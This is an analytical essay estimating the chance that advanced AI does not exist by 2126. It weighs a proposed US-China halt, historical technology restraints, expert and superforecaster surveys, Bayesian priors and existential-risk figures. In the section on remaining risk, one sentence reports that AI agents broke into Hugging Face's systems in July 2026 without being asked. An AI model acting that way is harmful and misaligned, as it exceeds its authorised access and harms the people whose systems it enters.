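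These steps resemble the early stages of a plan that Scher and colleagues sketched for reaching their treaty, in which the two leaders first renounce certain uses of AI and their officials then set up secure ways to communicate. The next steps would be harder, because each country would have to disclose its data centres and notify the other of large training runs. Neither has publicly agreed to do so. Bessent said after the November talks that the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

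Some politicians want a halt. After Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November about losing control to superintelligence, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". But a ban on superintelligence alone might still allow AI that matched human experts. The draft treaty aims to stop development earlier, before AI can automate AI research.

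Almost none of these people are asking for a century without advanced AI. OpenAI paused to improve its safeguards, and Amodei wants to slow progress. Scher and colleagues want a halt of "potentially decades", until researchers can build superintelligence safely. H.F. asked in an Effective Altruism Forum post why humanity could not give up AGI for good, and observed that even Yudkowsky would not go that far. H.F. later added a note doubting that a permanent halt, or even a long pause, was realistic.

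A temporary ban could nevertheless last much longer than its supporters intended. The draft treaty has no end date, and any change needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block any loosening. But the ban is meant to give safety research time to succeed, and success would remove the main reason for keeping it. A ban would last until 2126 only if that research kept falling short, or if people came to prefer a world without advanced AI.

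## How long past restraints on technology have lasted

A ban that prevented the development of advanced AI until 2126 would have to outlast almost every restraint on a modern technology. One of the oldest still in force is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, in which countries promised not to use chemical or biological weapons in war. It is more than a century old, but Italy used poison gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s.

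### What collections of cases have found

The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that somebody had good reason to pursue, but abandoned or pursued more slowly because of possible harm to others. According to the group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, then chose promising ones to study. They have investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists about a dozen other plausible cases that the project has not investigated.

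In all three cases people gave up a great deal. Geoengineering, for example, might be worth trillions of dollars a year. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concludes that social disapproval can hold back even such valuable technologies, especially when regulations support it. Scientists have most influence while a field is young, but a taboo that depends on a few respected people can end when one of them changes their mind. Hardly anyone published research on geoengineering until 2006, when the eminent climate scientist Paul Crutzen wrote a paper on it. Two years later the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

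Korzekwa's biggest doubt about these cases is whether anyone had a strong incentive to abandon restraint. Faster vaccine trials might have saved the world trillions of dollars during the Covid-19 pandemic, but drug companies would have kept little of that money. AI companies can expect to keep much more of the value they create, so these cases probably make restraint look easier than it would be for AI.

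The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper study. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) includes a 250-year restriction on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which nobody built. Japan's restriction is one of the few that lasted more than a century, but the shoguns had closed the country to most foreigners and faced no serious foreign enemy. Most of the evidence for worldwide pauses covers only about 50 years, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*.

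### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. No American reactor begun after 1978 operated until 2023, when the first of two new ones started up at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The pause in construction was slightly shorter than those 45 years, because work on the new Vogtle reactors began in 2013.

The decline began before the accident. Costs had been rising since about 1970 as regulators tightened safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Utilities were also cancelling orders before the accident because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected. New plants became too expensive to build, though the United States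 never banned nuclear power.

Other countries did ban nuclear power. In 1978 Austrians narrowly voted against switching on a finished reactor, and their ban still stands. Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. Germany shut its last reactors in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

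These were national decisions, so a country that kept building reactors broke no agreement. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear reactors and sells some of it to Italy. Even if there had been an agreement, breaking it secretly would have been nearly impossible, since a power station takes years to build and anyone can see it.

Restraint on nuclear power has weakened recently. In 2025 Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law, and Italy's government approved a bill to bring nuclear power back. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity for its data centres from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, a deal that would allow the reactor's owner to reopen it.

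The long pause also slowed research. AI Impacts points out that countries building reactors today still use types developed before 1970. Korzekwa attributes this to engineers building fewer reactors and so learning less about how to build them cheaply and safely. If a ban on AI slowed research in the same way, the authority enforcing it could lower its limit on computing power more slowly. But Korzekwa is very uncertain about this, because developers might be able to improve dangerous AI systems without putting many of them into use.

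### Human cloning and gene editing

Scottish researchers announced the first clone of an adult mammal, Dolly the sheep, in February 1997. Dozens of countries then banned human reproductive cloning. The United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the United States still has no federal ban. Still, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person in the nearly 30 years since Dolly was announced. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that a similar taboo might develop against making AI more capable.

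However, hardly anyone would gain by breaking the taboo on human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. In 2018 Chinese researchers reported implanting 79 cloned embryos to produce two live monkeys. A doctor who tried this with people would put many women through failed pregnancies to produce a child with no obvious advantage over any other. An army that cloned its best soldier would have to wait about 20 years before the clone could serve.

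Editing the genes of embryos is more tempting because it might prevent inherited diseases. Somebody broke the taboo only six years after the gene-editing method CRISPR was invented in 2012. In November 2018 a journalist found documents about a planned trial, and the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. By then the girls had been born. Several foreign scientists had known about the project. A Chinese court found that He's team had forged its ethics approval and jailed him for three years.

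China has since made such experiments a crime, and the only further birth reported is a third child from He's experiment. But in 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to research embryo editing.

An earlier restraint in genetics ended because the danger turned out to be smaller than biologists had feared. In 1974 they suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. American guidelines then prohibited the most dangerous of these, such as cloning DNA from highly infectious microbes, as Scher and colleagues recount. Regulators relaxed most of these rules within a few years.

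### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. No country openly has a biological weapons programme today.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It hoped to gain weapons that its enemies had given up. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leaders, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The convention had no inspectors who could have shown them they were wrong.

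In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Soviet biological weapons programme continued. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, since the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001.

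The largest known breach therefore continued for about 17 years after the treaty came into force, and the treaty survived it. A ban on advanced AI might not survive a breach that long, because the cheating country could finish building the AI in that time.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026 only nine have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep the weapons they already had and forbids every other member to acquire any. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Sweden had the ability to build a bomb by the late 1950s but formally gave up its programme in 1968. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, attributes this to cost, doubts about the bomb's military value and growing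 public opposition.

A country that builds nuclear weapons while others hold back can gain a powerful deterrent against invasion. India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa built six bombs in secret but dismantled them before joining in 1991.

Detection of secret nuclear weapons programmes has been better than for biological weapons, though far from perfect. International inspectors visited Iraq for years before the 1991 Gulf War but missed its secret weapons programme. After the war, governments agreed to give inspectors wider access. In 1992 inspectors found that samples of North Korea's plutonium did not match what it had declared, but this did not stop the programme. In 2002 an exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Israel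 and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor precedent for a world with no advanced AI, because five countries already had nuclear weapons when it began. A closer precedent is the American government's Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one analysis that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The analysis also says that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The Chinese government might similarly reject a halt to AI that left American companies ahead.

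### How advanced AI compares

Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in his book *The Coming Wave* that attempts to hold back widely useful technologies fail in the long run. Harrison replies that the long run can be as long as 300 years. Harrison also thinks it is better to compare AI with technologies that people had similar reasons to develop, such as profit or military advantage, even if those technologies had fewer uses.

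| Technology | How long the restraint has lasted | Military value | Commercial value | Visibility | Who could defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 48 years in Austria, never applied in France | Low | High | Very high | At least 30 countries |
| Human cloning | Nearly 30 years | Low | Low | Low | Many laboratories |
| Heritable gene editing | First known breach 6 years after CRISPR | Low | Possibly high | Low | Many laboratories |
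| Biological weapons | 51 years, with a large breach from the start | Moderate | None | Low | Dozens of countries |
| Nuclear weapons | 56 years, with several new nuclear states | Very high | None | Fairly high | Perhaps 40 countries |
| Advanced AI | No ban yet | Very high | Very high | High while it needs large data centres | A few companies now, many more if it needs less computing power |

Advanced AI would combine the military value of nuclear weapons with a commercial value at least as great as that of nuclear power. None of the other restraints in the table had to withstand both incentives. Maas adds that technologies have been easier to abandon when they took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the way. AI companies already earn billions of dollars from less advanced systems.

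The main advantage of an AI ban is that there are few capable developers, but this may not last. RAND compared AI with four earlier technologies, including encryption, and found that physical and non-physical assets are difficult to control in different ways. The American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export until 1996. But in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and people soon copied it around the world. A catastrophically dangerous AI model could be similarly hard to contain once it existed, because even small groups of chips might be able to run it, as *The Closing Window* (2026) warns.

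Most of these restraints also survived because a few breaches did not defeat their purpose. Nine nuclear-armed countries are much less dangerous than 25 would be, and one scientist's experiment did not make gene-edited children common. But a single project could develop advanced AI. Korzekwa similarly argues that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas one powerful AI system might threaten everyone. The taboo on human cloning has the best record in the table when judged by whether anyone has broken it even once, but it is also the restraint that people have the least reason to break.

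### Why the evidence is limited

Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint works, because the historical record favours technologies that somebody built. But AI Impacts looked for cases of successful restraint, so its collection leaves out most failed attempts. A reliable success rate would require a list of every technology that people seriously tried to stop, and no such list exists.

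It is also hard to tell a restraint from an ordinary commercial failure. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further than electric cars could with the batteries of the time. American nuclear power is even harder to classify, since regulation caused much of the cost that stopped it. If high costs alone hold back a technology, the pause may end once somebody finds a cheaper method.

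Even a well-documented restraint of 50 years is weak evidence that a ban could last a century. Suppose one kind of ban has a 0.7 per cent chance of failing each year and another has a 1.4 per cent chance. The first has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years and the second has a 49 per cent chance, so a ban that has lasted 50 years could easily be of either kind. But their chances of lasting a full century are about 50 and 25 per cent.

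## How likely failure is

No survey appears to have asked for the chance that advanced AI will still not exist in 2126. The closest question went to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, they estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median was 80 per cent for both experts and superforecasters.

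### When forecasters expect it

The panel's definition of AGI is similar to that of advanced AI but somewhat stricter. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as employing a human.

Panelists also said when they expected AGI if it arrived before 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Multiplying the experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under that condition by the 0.8 chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions.

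| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, AGI is more likely than not to exist by the late 2050s. The chance that it has not been developed falls from 40 per cent in 2065 to 20 per cent in 2100. If that chance kept halving every 35 years, it would be about 12 per cent in 2126.

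AI Impacts surveys a much larger group, researchers who have published at leading AI venues. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 1,580 respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. About 10 per cent of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

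When the same survey asked about occupations, researchers put the 50 per cent date for being able to automate all of them at 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together, and AI Impacts does not know why they are so far apart. The 2098 date would imply that failure by 2100 is nearly as likely as success, but full automation includes plumbing and nursing and so goes well beyond advanced AI.

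These answers also leave out some of the ways to fail. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents had to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science, and to judge what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. It is unclear whether they allowed for a ban. Forecasts for distant dates also depend on the analysts' judgement. Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, and Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must choose how to fit a curve to each set and how to combine the curves. A figure for 2126 may therefore reflect the shape of the curve more than anything the respondents believed.

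The forecasting website Metaculus, where anyone can enter a prediction, has the earliest dates. In 2026 its median forecast for the first "general AI system" was November 2030, with a 50% chance that it would arrive between March 2028 and October 2036. To count, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human by exchanging text, images and audio. It must also be able to assemble a model car. Neither task requires the ability to do research, so a system could qualify without being advanced AI.

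Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is unusual in covering more than a century. In August 2025, its forecasters gave a 1.4 per cent chance that general AI would arrive after 2199. That seems too low, since either a lasting ban or a collapse of civilisation could delay it that long. Hardly any of the forecasters will be alive in 2199 to learn their scores, so they have little reason to think carefully about such distant possibilities.

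Experts have often underestimated short-term progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. This might suggest that the panel's 80 per cent is also too low.

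But faster progress has changed forecasts for 2100 much less than forecasts for 2050. In the same institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5 per cent chance that AGI would exist by 2050 and a 75 per cent chance by 2100. Their answers in 2026 imply more than 40 per cent by 2050 but only 80 per cent by 2100. The questions differed, since the 2022 one depended on whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Still, if forecasters mainly doubted that the technology would work, four years of rapid progress should have removed more of their doubt about 2100. Some of the remaining doubt is probably about wars, bans and definitions.

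### What the remaining 20 per cent contains

The panel's remaining 20 per cent therefore covers more than a technical plateau. It includes futures in which the effort stalls, a disaster interrupts it, or governments agree to stop. It also includes futures in which advanced AI exists but fails the panel's test, for example because an army keeps the only system secret or because the system costs six times as much as a human professional.

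The panel might also disagree about whether AGI had arrived. A panelist who was certain that AGI would exist by 2090, but saw a 10 per cent chance that most colleagues would never accept that it had arrived, should have answered 90 per cent. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post about an earlier question to the same panel, similarly distinguishes predicting how panelists will vote from predicting the event they vote on. Panelists could also agree too soon that AGI had arrived, which would make the 80 per cent too high as an estimate for advanced AI.

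Few surveys separate the reasons for failure. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel which factors might prevent AGI by 2040, but those factors might delay it only briefly. A survey by the news site Cybernews comes closer to isolating the technical reasons. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. About 52 per cent thought AGI would need a fundamental discovery, but only four people (3.9 per cent) thought nobody could ever build it. Another 22 per cent thought it already existed.

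The answers suggest that many researchers doubt current methods but expect somebody to find better ones. However, four researchers out of 103 does not imply a 4 per cent probability of failure, and the other 99 might still expect a plateau lasting a century.

A single median can also hide large disagreements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a 2025 survey of experts on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81 per cent, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent. The review also warns that such surveys may attract people who are unusually optimistic about AI, which would make failure look less likely than it is.

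### Estimating from past failure

Another approach relies on how long people have already tried to build AGI rather than on expert opinion. In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated the chance of AGI from the viewpoint of someone who knew only that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956, when AI became a field, and had not yet succeeded. He called the resulting estimates *semi-informative priors* because they use a little information about the problem but none about how well AI works.

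Let *f* be the chance that the researchers would have succeeded in their first year. After *n* years of failure, the chance that they succeed in the next year is

1 / (*n* + 1/*f*).

Each failure makes the problem look harder, so the chance falls slowly. Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious research goals and took 1/300 as a central value for *f*. By 2026, after 70 years, the yearly chance had fallen to 1 in 370. The chance of at least *m* more years without success is

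(*n* + 1/*f* − 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1).

With *n* = 70, *m* = 100 and *f* = 1/300, this is 369/469, or about 79 per cent. The result depends a good deal on *f*:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of no success by 2126 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 300 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

Davidson also tried versions that defined an attempt as a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computing power, rather than as a calendar year. In those versions, a year contains many attempts when these inputs grow quickly, and may contain hardly any when growth stalls. After combining several versions, he put the chance of AGI at about 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. That implies a chance of failure by 2100 of about 80 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for the LEAP panel.

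Most of this difference comes from what Davidson deliberately left out. His method would give the same answer whether the AI of 2026 could solve research-level mathematics or could barely add. To include such evidence, suppose that the progress of recent years was *k* times as likely in a world that will have advanced AI by 2126 as in one that won't. Bayes' rule then says

odds of failure after the evidence = odds of failure before / *k*.

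Before taking into account that computers can solve research problems, the odds of failure are 369 to 100, or a 79 per cent chance. Let *k* be how many times more likely we would be to see such computers if advanced AI is less than a century away than if it is not. The chance of failure falls to 42 per cent if *k* is 5, 27 per cent if it is 10, and 16 per cent if it is 20. Nobody can measure *k*, but it should be well above 1, because such computers would be surprising if AI were about to prove too hard for another century.

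Rapid progress makes a technical plateau less likely, but it does little to rule out interruption or agreed restraint. A world that will ban advanced AI in 2035, or lose its industry to a war in 2040, could look the same in 2026 as one that is about to succeed. Rapid progress might even make a ban more likely by frightening governments.

### Multiplying many steps

Forecasters can also divide the question into steps and multiply the probabilities of each. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this for the arrival by 2043 of "transformative AGI", a system that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They gave each of ten steps a probability, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. The last row below combines their three estimates for war, pandemic and depression.

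| What must happen by 2043 | Probability | Does advanced AI need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Yes |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | Probably |
| AI work costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | No |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | No |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | No |
| Regulation does not derail the work | 70% | Yes |
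| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | Yes |
| No disaster derails the work | 60% | Yes |

Multiplying these estimates gives 0.4 per cent. But advanced AI could exist without robots, cheap labour or enough chips to serve the whole economy. Leaving out those three steps raises the product to about 9 per cent. This figure is only a rough guide, because the other estimates are conditional on the omitted steps succeeding. For instance, regulators might be less alarmed by an AI system that cost $1,000 an hour.

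Most of the remaining steps are also much easier to complete by 2126 than by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI is possible and likely, and say its chances are substantially higher after 2043. A very low probability of AGI by 2043 is therefore compatible with a high probability by 2126.

The standard objection to such calculations is that multiplying many probabilities gives a low number almost automatically. Ten steps that each have a 90 per cent chance of success have only a 35 per cent chance of all succeeding. People also tend to treat steps as more independent than they are, and to overlook other routes to the same result. Critics call this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In the online discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one reader objected that cheap AI and enormous chip production were strongly correlated. If AI became cheap to run, for example, companies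 would have more reason to build chip factories.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, but replied that their 46 per cent estimate for chips and power already reflected this and would otherwise have been much lower. They concede in their paper that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say they avoided overlooking other routes by choosing steps general enough to cover almost any design. Their main specific assumption is that AGI by 2043 would run on conventional chips from expensive factories. This defence of the method is reasonable, but it doesn't make a guess such as 40 per cent for faster learning any more reliable.

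Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also multiply probabilities, but they do so to estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity. That happens only if a plateau in AI progress, a ban, alignment and oversight all fail to prevent it. If each safeguard has an even chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent. If each has only a 10 per cent chance, it is 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent. Here a long chain of probabilities may make destruction look too unlikely, because the safeguards can fail together. For example, a sudden breakthrough might end a plateau and leave no time to agree on a ban or develop good oversight.

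Only the plateau and the ban would prevent powerful AI from existing at all. With a 10 per cent chance for each, the chance that nobody ever builds it is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a world that goes without powerful AI for thousands of years. That period includes the next hundred years, so anyone who accepts a 19 per cent probability for their scenario should put the probability of no powerful AI within a century at 19 per cent or higher.

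### A combined estimate

The following example shows how the routes to failure combine. The inputs are illustrations rather than measurements. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a technical plateau or a stalled effort prevents advanced AI until 2126. If neither does, there is a 5 per cent chance that an interruption does. If that doesn't happen either, there is a 10 per cent chance that agreed restraint does. The chance of failure is then

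1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 19 per cent.

Restraint contributes about 9 percentage points of this total, and the other two inputs about 5 each. The total is close to the LEAP panel's 20 per cent by coincidence. This similarity is not evidence for either figure, because the panel answered a different question with an earlier deadline.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

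| Input | Low value | Total chance of failure | High value | Total chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau or stalled effort | 2% | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Interruption | 1% | 15% | 16% | 28% |
| Agreed restraint | 1% | 11% | 30% | 37% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' guesses for derailment by 2100 imply the high value for interruption, which is probably too high for advanced AI. The chance of failure is 4 per cent with all three inputs at their low values and 53 per cent with all three at their high values.

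Restraint matters most in this example because its plausible values cover the widest range. Adding one percentage point to any of the three inputs raises the total by about the same amount, 0.9 of a point. Evidence about AI capabilities can narrow the range for a plateau, and the history of recovery from disasters gives some guide to interruption. Restraint is harder to estimate because governments have never seriously attempted a worldwide ban on advanced AI.

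The multiple-stage fallacy could also distort this calculation. Someone who listed ten ways to fail and gave each a 5 per cent chance would get a total of about 40 per cent. Anyone who splits one kind of failure into several should split its probability among them. For example, entries for a shortage of chips and a shortage of electricity should share the probability of a stalled effort.

The 10 per cent for restraint comes from multiplying two guesses, a 20 per cent chance that a worldwide ban begins before anyone builds advanced AI and a 50 per cent chance that such a ban then lasts until 2126. Both guesses look somewhat generous. If the forecasts are right, governments may have only a few decades to agree on a ban, and perhaps much less. A ban with an even chance of lasting a century would also be more durable than most past restraints. If the chance of lasting until 2126 were only 25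 per cent, restraint would fall to 5 per cent and the total to about 14 per cent.

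## How much risk remains without advanced AI

Over a century without advanced AI, the world would still face dangers from nuclear weapons, climate change and laboratories that can alter viruses. Several published estimates of existential risk list such dangers separately, so leaving out AI gives a rough first estimate of the remaining risk.

### Existing estimates with AI taken out

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 6. He put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, figures he also discussed in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020). He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. Most of the rest came from unforeseen human-made dangers (1 in 30) and other human-made dangers (1 in 50). Subtracting AI's 10 per cent from the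 total of about 17 per cent leaves about 7 per cent, but adding up his other figures gives about 9 per cent because he rounded them all.

The other main source is a forecasting tournament from 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The table compares the tournament's figures with Ord's, which also include catastrophes that some people survive.

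| | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| All causes except AI | 7 to 9% | about 3% | about 0.6% |

Excluding AI removes roughly half the risk in each column, but the remaining risk differs more than tenfold between columns. The last row is approximate because medians from different questions do not subtract exactly. The superforecasters' figures for pandemics and nuclear war add up to less than 0.1 per cent, so most of their remaining 0.6 per cent has no named cause.

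Leaving AI aside, the two groups of forecasters agree much more closely about the risk of catastrophe than about the risk of extinction. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of one by 2100, and a 12 per cent chance of one caused by AI. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and about 2 per cent. That leaves about 8 per cent for all other causes among the experts and about 7 per cent among the superforecasters. The groups' main disagreement about these other causes is whether a catastrophe would go on to kill everyone.

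It is hard to say which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for germs and nuclear weapons, so a general outlook on risk may explain part of the gap between the groups. Participants were paid to debate for months, but few changed their minds.

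Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* points out that if AI has not killed everyone by 2100, that will hardly show whether 3 per cent or 0.4 per cent was the better estimate of the risk. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. When researchers asked the public for odds instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold.

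Ord asked readers to treat his numbers only as showing the right order of magnitude, a caveat quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. In *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, Fodor (2020) disputes Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, which make up most of his total.

About four years after the book came out, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that climate scientists had considered, and they had become more confident that the climate would not respond in an extreme way. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was about to run out, and a foundation that supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had left the field.

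Ord found that several companies produced Covid-19 vaccines within a year, although experts had expected it to take at least two. But he also found that governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and that scientists kept making some pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

### Why subtraction is not enough

In most versions of a century without advanced AI, people would still have the AI of 2026, which already affects other dangers. Ord warns that language models could help people with little training to make and release dangerous germs. Very few people want to do this, but the chance that someone will do it rises with the number who can. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents could break into a real company's computers without anyone asking them to. Neither Ord's table nor the tournament's counts such misuse separately, and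 both are older than these systems.

Less advanced AI also helps with defence. For instance, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, which may speed up the search for drugs. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a century of AI at roughly this level, and the answer could raise or lower the risk estimates.

A second problem is that nobody asked these forecasters to imagine a world without advanced AI. A forecaster who expected AI to design vaccines in days by 2060 may have given a low figure for pandemics for that reason, and the figure would be too low if advanced AI never arrived. Another may have given a higher figure because they expected AI to design the pathogen. Some of Ord's "unforeseen" dangers are presumably technologies that AI would have helped to invent. The 0.6 to 9 per cent left over from the table is therefore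 only a starting point for estimating the risk without advanced AI.

### How the risk adds up over centuries

If the risk in each century is *r* and never changes, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is

(1 − *r*)^*n*.

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 39% | 0.008% |
| 3% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.6% | 94% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |
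| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% |

The first three rows use the estimates that remain when AI is excluded. The last row is close to the risk from nature alone. Researchers who studied the record of natural disasters and the survival of other mammals put that risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01 per cent a century.

If the risk stayed at 9 per cent per century, humanity would probably survive to 2126 but probably not for another thousand years. At 0.1 per cent per century, it would very likely survive the thousand years too. The long-run outlook therefore depends more on whether the risk later falls than on its exact level this century.

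Uncertainty about *r* also makes long-run survival more likely than it would be if *r* were known to equal its average. Suppose someone thinks the risk per century is equally likely to be 9 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving 100 centuries is then the average of its chances in the two cases, which is about 45 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the case where the risk is 0.1 per cent. If the risk were known to be 4.55 per cent, the average of the two, the chance of survival would be only 1 per cent.

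### Why it matters whether the danger ends

According to the time of perils hypothesis, the present danger will end if humanity survives it. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations pass through a similar period of danger after discovering science, and that some do not survive it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that much depends on the hypothesis and that the evidence for it is poor.

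His argument, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), starts with a simple model. Suppose each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the risk *r* never changes. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, because humanity probably won't last long. At 0.1 per cent per century, it is worth 999 centuries.

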